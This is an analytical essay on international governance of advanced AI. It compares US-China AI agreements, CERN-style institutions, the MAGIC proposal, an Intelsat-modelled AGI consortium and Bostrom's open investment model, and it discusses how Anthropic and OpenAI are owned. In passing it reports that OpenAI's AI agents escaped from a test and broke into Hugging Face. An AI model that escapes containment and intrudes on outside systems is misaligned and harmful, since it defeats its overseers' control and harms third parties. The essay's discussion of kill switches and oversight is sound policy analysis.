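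Inspectors who searched every building in China would still miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The US Commerce Department restricted such remote access on November 16, 2026. A treaty would need cloud companies to report who rents large numbers of chips, wherever the chips are.

Model weights are the hardest part to verify because, although inspectors can watch a missile being destroyed, nobody can prove that every copy of a file is gone. A treaty could therefore limit future training more reliably than it could undo past training. Close inspection might also reveal valuable methods. Acheson's committee expected the first atomic disclosures to save at most a year. A disclosure that saved China a year would more than erase the present American lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI itself might help monitor arms control, but both governments would first have to trust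 the AI doing the monitoring.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The agreements so far do not require either country to open any data center to inspection. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). At their Washington summit in September, they established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

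Neither statement defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US government could quickly explain that it had not ordered an attack. Bessent said in November that the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A leader gives up little by sharing safety tests, because the tests improve the safety of a rival's AI more than its capabilities.

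Trump has ruled out going much further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said some people thought it was two years. Epoch AI puts the average lead at seven months. In 1946 the consultants thought the American atomic monopoly might last between five and 20 years, but the Soviets ended it in about three and a half. A government that overestimates its lead will also overestimate what it would lose by sharing control.

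The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in 2024, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*.

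*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement will work. It would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would need access to each side's command systems and could not easily tell an officer who weighs a decision from one who approves whatever the AI recommends. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise under pressure. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think a weaker country that was falling further behind might be tempted to automate its own.

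The agreement doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI, so it does little about racing, though it might make an accidental war less likely. It could also make a coup harder by keeping people in the armed forces who could refuse orders. But that depends on who has to be involved, and the agreement as Bessent described it would allow a president or party leader to give the order alone.

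## A CERN for AI and a multinational monopoly on advanced AI

Several proposals for a "CERN for AI" are named after the nuclear physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries agreed to build in 1953, seven years after the great powers failed to put atomic energy under an international authority. The proposals differ widely. Some would give scientists more computers, and others would create a laboratory to study the safety of companies' models. A few would make one institution the only legal developer of advanced AI in the world, and only these would centralize AGI.

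### CERN's rules

The founding states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) in Paris, and it took effect in September 1954. It limits the laboratory to pure research and closely related work, and rules out military work. CERN has to publish its results or otherwise make them available, but a member state may withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

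A council of member states governs CERN. Each state sends up to two delegates, usually a government official and a scientist, but has one vote. The council decides most questions by simple majority. It needs the votes of two-thirds of all members to start a major new program or to appoint or dismiss a director-general, and the votes of all members to admit a new country. A state that owes more than two years' contributions normally loses its vote. The staff may not take instructions from any government.

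The council sets contributions every three years according to national income, so large countries pay far more than small ones for the same single vote. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. Governments have put up with this for 70 years, perhaps because losing a vote about a particle accelerator does them little harm. The United States would have much more to lose if other countries could outvote it on AGI, and in 1946 the Soviet Union rejected a plan under which it expected to be outvoted. (Intelsat, the satellite consortium, tied votes to investment instead.)

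CERN also never had to close down a competitor. No company was selling particle collisions, and CERN's convention does not stop others from building accelerators. When CERN's first large machine started up in 1959, an American laboratory was finishing a similar one. A physicist might have missed out on a Nobel Prize by losing that contest, but the loss would not have bankrupted a company or endangered a country.

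### Shared computers for European science

In July 2024, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN" (The Next Web, 2024). The Commission has since applied the CERN comparison to a scattered set of programs. By April 2026 the EU had 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and startups time on European supercomputers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. The Commission had also received 76 expressions of interest in building much larger "gigafactories", and in July it opened a call for seven of them, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

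In June the Commission also chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a model with more than 400 billion parameters. The model is to cover all 24 official EU languages and be open for anyone to use (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). In October a program called RAISE began collecting pledges of computing power, data and access to models for scientists. Nvidia and Google DeepMind were among the first donors (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). CERN itself is taking part by developing a large physics model with the French company Mistral.

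Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, complain that none of this resembles CERN. They help run an association of European AI laboratories that has long campaigned for a CERN for AI. They credit CERN's success to a binding treaty, independence from industry and from any single government, and public funding that lasts for decades. They also think it matters that CERN has a single main site and that visiting scientists take what they learn back home. Their complaint about the name is fair. But their aim is to make Europe less dependent on American technology, and even their version would leave every other developer free to continue.

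Some Europeans want to move much faster. A group of experts including the economist Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate, and Margrethe Vestager, a former EU commissioner, wrote *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026). The strategy's goal is for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). In November an EU envoy said that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

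Plans like these don't reduce racing, and if they succeed they will add a competitor. They might spread power a little, because nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If Europe had 15% of the world's computing capacity, it could also withhold that capacity from a foreign AGI project that ignored its wishes.

### A laboratory for safety research

Chatham House's *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (2024) includes an essay on an international laboratory that would study AI safety, probably without building the most capable models. The laboratory could develop tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to provide, and compare rival companies' models if the companies gave it access.

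That dependence on companies is the design's main weakness. Chatham House warns that the laboratory would learn of new dangers late, and that safety researchers who joined it might end up further from the systems they most need to watch. Companies might worry about theft if the laboratory held copies of their models, and might also gain too much influence over its work. A legal right of access would solve part of this problem. Without one, an outside laboratory would probably have heard only afterward about the OpenAI test whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

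A safety laboratory would have little power to abuse, because it would not control the strongest AI. Its effect on racing is less clear. Shared safety methods would make it easier for everyone to be cautious, but Stafford and colleagues' model suggests that a partial fix can also lead a hesitant state to deploy a dangerous system.

### A public developer with private competitors

*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a Belgian research group, proposes an institution that would both build and study general-purpose models. It would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. By comparison, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

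Representatives of the member governments would form the board, and companies could only advise. The founders would be EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could later become partial members, with no vote and no access to sensitive work. Members that leaked technology or deliberately obstructed the mission could lose their voting rights or, in extreme cases, their membership.

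The institution would share less as its models grew more dangerous. At first it would publish them for anyone to use. Once that became too risky, it would license the weights to vetted companies, and for the most dangerous models it would keep the weights and sell access itself. This would limit misuse, but it would also concentrate control of the most powerful systems. To counter this, the blueprint proposes a governance plan, adopted in advance, that would add checks whenever the models passed certain thresholds. That is better than inventing the checks in a crisis, though the board could presumably change the plan.

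The Centre for Future Generations and Hoos and Irgens disagree about the institution's legal form. The centre wants a "joint undertaking" under existing EU law, because a supercomputing body of that type was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Hoos and Irgens prefer a treaty, which takes longer but would make the institution harder for the Commission to control. In a submission to the Commission, the centre also suggested that RAISE could become the institution's research hub.

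The blueprint would not stop private companies from building more powerful models. The institution would therefore be one more competitor, though its designers hope it would set an example of caution that others follow.

### MAGIC

In April 2023, the investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute, proposed a far more drastic plan in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, an essay for the Financial Times. Experts would work in an "island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks, on AI far more capable than people. Every other attempt to build such AI would be illegal, and nobody could sell the results until the experts had shown that they were safe.

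Six months later, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an institution along these lines. MAGIC would be exclusive, focused on safety, highly secure, and open to all countries that accepted its rules. Its members would ban everyone else from training models above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments would require cloud companies, which already track how much computing their customers use, to block larger runs. Members would check one another's enforcement, keep a directory of advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. Specialized AI, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue as before.

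| | CERN | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pure physics research | Developing advanced AI as safely as possible |
| Rivals | May build their own accelerators | May not train models above the threshold |
| Results | CERN must make them available | MAGIC vets them before sharing, even with members |
| Staff | Often take their knowledge home | Face background checks, non-compete clauses and possible prison for leaks |
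| Voting | One vote per member | Left open |
| Site | Geneva | A neutral country, such as Singapore |

MAGIC would start by rebuilding models about as capable as the best existing ones (GPT-4 in 2023) in a form that researchers could understand and keep within limits. It would build a more capable system only after proving the previous one safe. If it could not prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be specialized scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing a discovery about a disease costs almost nothing, so every member could benefit. General-purpose AI would come later, and members would then have to agree on how to divide much larger gains.

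Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, added an emergency system for halting a training run or withdrawing a model, with regular drills. In this version, MAGIC would also regulate private companies' training runs below the banned level, or certify the bodies that did. This would give MAGIC a conflict of interest, since it could protect its monopoly by declaring other people's work dangerous. A separate inspectorate would be safer and could also inspect MAGIC.

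Hausenloy and colleagues compare the ban to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But manufacturers of those chemicals could switch to substitutes that did much the same job. The equivalent for MAGIC would be a safer kind of AI that worked as well as today's, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet that anyone can build it. They also leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan. The consortium that Sam Altman reportedly described to OpenAI's staff would come close to MAGIC only if its member companies also stopped building frontier models on their own.

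### Cheating and staying outside

MAGIC would end racing only if nobody else could train advanced AI, which would be difficult to ensure. A training run at its proposed threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months, and those chips fit in 40 servers. Better algorithms make the problem worse. If they cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 would achieve what took 27 times as much compute in late 2023, somewhat more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. To block every model that the original threshold would have blocked in 2023, MAGIC would by now have had to lower it to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which a dozen H100s could perform in three months.

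The paper recommends lowering the threshold over time to address this problem, but admits that a compute limit might eventually stop working. A ban on training also does nothing about powerful models that people have already downloaded, which a cheater could build on. MAGIC could therefore hold back the largest new models for some years, but it would have to use that time to make AI safer or prepare defenses against what others would eventually build.

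Even a ban that some developers evade might make development much safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, suppose an American project has a capability of 0.9 and a Chinese one 0.8, and each regards the other's victory as a disaster. The leader's safety level is then only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Now suppose both join MAGIC, which also has a capability of 0.9, and the strongest developer outside it has a capability of 0.3. MAGIC can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. But this assumes that MAGIC knows how far behind the outsider is, and a rumor of a secret project could make it hurry.

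The result would be much worse if China or the United States stayed out. MAGIC would then be one side in the existing race, and its refusal to sell chips would give the country that stayed out another reason to make its own. That country would also have the motive for a preemptive attack that Katzke and Futerman describe, even if MAGIC's members said they were acting for humanity.

### Could members refuse the host?

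Under the concentration-centered definition, the main question is who would control the world's only advanced AI. The paper sets no voting rules, and it suggests that security may require excluding most member countries from the most advanced research. Those countries would receive some of the benefits, but they would have to rely on insiders' accounts of what the AI could do.

CERN had 23 members in mid-2024, according to Chatham House, so the two-thirds majority needed to approve a new program or dismiss the director-general was 16 votes. If an AGI consortium copied these rules and counted each large training run as a new program, any eight countries could block a run, but any eight could also keep a dangerous director in office. The consortium would do better to require a large majority to start a run and only a small minority to stop it, and to make its director easy to remove.

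Chatham House writes that CERN's voting system ensures that no single member can abuse its position. That is probably true of CERN, which has little worth seizing. MAGIC would have the world's most capable AI and the computers to run it, and soldiers who occupied its site would control both. The other members could vote against the occupation, but they would already have closed their own companies' frontier projects.

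The paper suggests Singapore as the host because it is stable, technically skilled and on good terms with both the United States and China. A small host is less likely than a superpower to try to dominate the world, but it could not stop a superpower from seizing the facility. The paper allows for a network of fewer than ten laboratories, so MAGIC could spread its sites over several countries, as the 1946 plan would have done with atomic plants. If several members each had chips and a copy of the weights, no host would have exclusive access, but thieves would have more sites to target.

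Members could instead keep a single encrypted copy of the weights and split the key, so that several governments had to agree before anyone could run the model. This would not protect a model already running when the host sent in its troops. Licensed chips like those Hastings-Woodhouse proposes might protect it, if several members had to renew the licenses.

With protections like these, MAGIC could be better than a national monopoly under both definitions, because a leader who wanted to seize the AI would have to overcome other governments as well as domestic law. Without the protections, its members would have helped build a national project for the host, or for whichever power could control the host, and banned the companies that might have competed with it.

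### Speed and secrecy

European governments first formally agreed to plan CERN in February 1952, and it was established two and a half years later. A European developer that took so long to set up would have trouble catching up with American companies. MAGIC would not need to catch up if the ban came first. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that the United States and a few other countries would stop their own developers and then build a treaty on those national bans. But the countries that moved first would give up profits and medical advances before MAGIC had produced anything. If the laboratory then spent years unable to prove its models safe, as its rules allow, members would face growing pressure to leave. A single laboratory might also choose the wrong approach, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that several independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

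Secrecy is a harder problem because it would remove two of CERN's greatest strengths. CERN publishes its work, and its scientists take what they learn back to their home countries. MAGIC would have to treat both as leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, with its 130,000 workers, as proof that a large organization can keep a secret, but Soviet spies obtained secrets from that project. MAGIC would be even more exposed to spying because it would recruit researchers from countries that spy on one another.

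MAGIC might also have to keep its safety research secret. The proposal notes that a method for getting the same abilities from a smaller, safer model could also make a large, dangerous one much more capable. It would therefore have MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. MAGIC could still report accidents and test results without revealing how its models worked. But before building anything more capable, it would have to prove that its last system was safe. Scientists elsewhere could not check that proof if publishing it would show them how to build the system.

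## An AGI consortium modeled on Intelsat, and shared ownership of a private developer

MAGIC's designers left its voting rules open. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, has since proposed an AGI consortium that borrows some rules from Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States and its allies founded in 1964. The United States would have most of the votes but would need its allies' consent for the most important decisions. Nick Bostrom has suggested leaving AGI to private companies and letting people and governments around the world buy shares in them.

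### Intelsat's temporary American majority

In 1961 the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and President Kennedy promised a satellite system for the whole world. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the US government didn't leave the job to AT&T. AT&T planned a system that would mostly have served the busy routes to Europe, while the government wanted to win over developing countries. In 1962 Congress set up a company, COMSAT, to build the system with foreign partners. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat under interim agreements.

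Members invested, and voted, in proportion to their expected use, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The American share began at 61%. (Forethought gives 60.1%, probably by mistake. New members could take up to 17% of the votes, proportionally from every founder, which would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%. But Forethought also says that the American share could never fall below 50.5%, which fits a start of 61%.)

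Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5% of the total. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States then needed only Canada, Japan and Australia, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

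The founders had promised to renegotiate, and permanent agreements took effect in 1973. These capped the American share at 40%, regardless of how much the country used the system, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems. COMSAT handed management of the network over to Intelsat by 1979. American negotiators had expected to lose influence and had cared most about controlling the early choices, such as which type of satellite to build. A Soviet rival stayed small, but regional satellites and fiber-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

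Intelsat shows that a leading country can share control of a valuable technology and later give up its majority. But the United States risked little by doing so, because its armed forces had their own satellites and other countries were catching up anyway. With AGI, the leader might be further ahead when the time came to renegotiate. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence. They leave open whether anyone could enforce the agreement against a member with a decisive strategic advantage.

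### Nine founders and a limit on training

MacAskill set out his own design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later.

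Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the consortium approved and could check that the model would not learn to automate much of AI research. That limit is 1,000 times MAGIC's, so inspectors would have far fewer data centers to watch. The consortium could change the limit as algorithms improved. It would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks a long lead and the ability to stop when necessary would be worth it.

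Two technical measures would restrain the host. Half the project's computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of six of the nine. Like the first Intelsat, the arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

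### Counting the votes

The United States would own 52% of the consortium, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries that obeyed the training limit would share 10%, whether or not they joined. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote. Forethought rejects one vote per country because that would give each of about 100 small countries at least 100 times the American voting power per person. It also opposes allocating votes by population, because a country might use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens.

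Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and limits on what the AI may be told to do. The United States and the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass them.

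The United States could get those votes without its fellow founders, however, because it needs only about 14.7% from others and the non-founding owners could hold up to 33%. To prevent it from bypassing its closest allies, MacAskill would also require two-thirds of the founders to agree. Any four founders could then block a major decision. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would together hold only 7.5% of the votes.

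The draft treaty in the appendix omits this second test. That makes it much more important whether unsold shares and non-voting shares held by companies count toward the total, which MacAskill doesn't specify.

| Equity that counts in a vote | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 87% |
| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

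If unsold shares didn't count, the United States would start with just over two-thirds of the votes and could make every major decision alone. It would remain in that position if companies bought all the shares on sale. A treaty based on this design would need to include the founders' test and specify which shares count.

The list of major decisions also omits starting a training run, so the United States could order a larger one by itself, provided that the run complied with a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes had approved. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so members could never vote to enforce it against the United States. Bernard Baruch tried to avoid that problem in 1946 by insisting that no country should be able to veto its own punishment.

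### If the United States refused

The other founders would therefore need the kill switches and the divided weights most if the United States broke the agreement, but the draft treaty omits both. In a footnote to the Forethought note, MacAskill concedes that "plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for" the kill switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

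Suppose the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them after an American seizure. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, the United States would need about eight months to make up the loss. Its current lead over China is roughly that long, so the threat might deter a seizure while the race was close, but it would do little to deter a government whose AI already gave it a decisive advantage.

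Neither dividing the weights nor splitting the key to MAGIC's weights would protect a model that was already running when troops arrived. Bostrom describes a better kill switch, which shuts down a data center unless enough countries keep sending it signed messages. If nine countries took part and the data center needed messages from at least four, any six could shut it down by not sending theirs. An attacker who cut the cables would also shut it down. But the chips would have to resist tampering by a government that possessed them.

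The allies would have the most influence before the United States had all the chips it needed. The Netherlands could refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, for example, or several countries could threaten to supply China instead. MacAskill thinks governments might go that far if they expected AI to improve explosively and leave them powerless. But he thinks it more likely that American leaders will see AI as another technology like electricity. The main attraction of a consortium would then be sharing the cost.

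Forethought has since dropped this line of research. MacAskill still tentatively favors an international project over the other feasible options, but says he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI will speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Either would reduce the value of a monopoly that could pause at the crucial moment, which is the main benefit his design offers under the race-centered definition.

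### Bostrom's open investment model

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model that builds on existing companies. One or more private developers would build AGI under rules set by a host government, probably the American one. Anyone in the world could buy shares, including foreign governments, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. If the host government merged the companies or suppressed all but one, the result would be a centralized project with private shareholders.

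He gives three main reasons. Courts and investors already know how property rights work, whereas a new international body would have to invent its own rules under enormous pressure. Rich and powerful people who owned shares would have a selfish reason to oppose a government seizure. And work could begin without a treaty, although governments could add one later.

The host government would have to convince foreign investors that it would not confiscate a company worth trillions of dollars. Bostrom suggests public promises, laws and treaties, as well as putting data centers and even model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold the keys to his kill switch, so that they could shut down the American data centers if the US government violated investors' rights.

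Owning shares may give little control. In Bostrom's example, three classes of share carry one, ten and 1,000 votes. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest had one vote each, that 1% would have 91% of the votes. He says that both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but his model allows companies to spread only the profits.

### Who owns Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, after the largest initial public offering on record. The company and some existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Up to 20% of the shares were for small investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Amazon and Google each held a stake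 worth more than $100 billion at the offering price.

Public shareholders can't elect any of Anthropic's directors on their own. An independent trust chooses four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Each founder gets one vote on how to use that share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, so four people could presumably decide. Each founder also owns ordinary shares worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, but these carry only 1.6% of the votes, by Financial Express' figures. A foreign government that bought as many ordinary shares would also get 1.6%.

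The trust is supposed to represent the public interest, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

OpenAI is still private. Its original nonprofit received 26% of the company in an October 2025 restructuring, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The nonprofit appoints the board, although Microsoft's 27% stake is slightly larger, according to Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026). In November 2026 OpenAI raised about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The new investors included a group from the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI was working with banks to reach small investors, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

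The industry has therefore moved toward the investment half of Bostrom's model while keeping control within a small group. It has not adopted his protections against government seizure, and the US government has even discussed taking shares in the companies.

### Would either slow the race?

Like MAGIC, MacAskill's consortium would end the race among its members' companies, but not the race with any country that stayed out. Countries that rejected the training limit would lose all AI-related trade, which might persuade a small country to comply but might make China race harder.

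Companies would still compete under open investment alone. It might reduce the pressure to win, though, because a country that owns part of its rival's project loses less by coming second. Suppose that two fully hostile rivals each bought 20% of the other's project and cared only about profit. Each would earn a quarter as much from the other's victory as from its own, so enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would fall from 1 to 0.75, and the average risk of disaster from 67% to about 56%. But governments also care about military power, which dividends don't replace. Bostrom concedes that shares alone would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects, especially if Washington might refuse to sell them the strongest AI.

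Selling shares to the public could also put a developer under pressure to hurry. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as saying the company would not slow down alone. But by December 2, Amodei had announced a halt to work on Anthropic's most advanced models. Public shareholders lacked the votes to stop him. The founders' control made the pause easier, but it would equally protect founders who wanted to race.

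### Would either prevent a coup?

An American president who wanted to seize the consortium's AI would have to deal with foreign governments that held the kill switches and most pieces of the weights. That is a stronger check than any inside a national project, if the devices work and the United States accepts them. Several governments could still collude, but they would be harder to organize than one president's subordinates.

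Bostrom argues that his model reduces the danger of extreme concentrations of power because the company and the host government would each limit the other. Many shareholders would also be watching. But shareholders vote at meetings, and a coup with advanced AI might be over before they could call one. Investors also mainly want to protect their property, so they might support a regime that promised to respect it.

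If Bostrom's foreign data centers and kill switches made it harder for a government to take over a company, they would also make it harder for the government to stop a chief executive who was attempting a coup. The countries with the keys could still shut down the company's computers, so it would matter whether they were allowed to do so when the company broke the law, and not only when the government did.

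### What poorer countries would get

MacAskill admits that his consortium would underrepresent most of humanity. It would set aside 10% for countries in good standing, with half divided equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9%, just short of the 1% required for a seat on the board, though MacAskill measures that 1% by investment. The eight smaller founders, including New Zealand with about five million people, would average twice India's share.

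Still, India would get its 0.9% for free, while under open investment a poor country gets only what it, its citizens or a charity can afford to buy. Bostrom replies that poor countries would do even worse under an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while he puts the ownership of the world's stocks at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. Stock ownership is more equal, but mainly because it includes well-off people in other countries. The comparison also covers only ownership, and votes at Anthropic are much more concentrated than shares.

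Taxes are another reason for foreign countries to prefer a consortium. Bostrom notes that a company pays tax mainly to the country where it is incorporated, so the United States would tax an American AGI company's profits before foreign shareholders received any. A treaty could exempt the consortium from such taxes.

### Which is more likely to happen?

Intelsat's founders went from an American law to a signed agreement in only two years. But the United States wanted that agreement, and an AGI consortium would require the country to give foreign governments a way to switch off its best computers. Open investment can start without such a concession, as Anthropic's listing shows.

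The listing also weakens one of MacAskill's arguments for why the United States might join a consortium. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would make allies' money welcome. Anthropic alone has already committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. But private money may run short. OpenAI cut its fundraising target for this autumn from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more doubtful about spending on AI infrastructure. If those doubts persisted, companies would have more reason to welcome government money, and allied governments could ask for votes in return.
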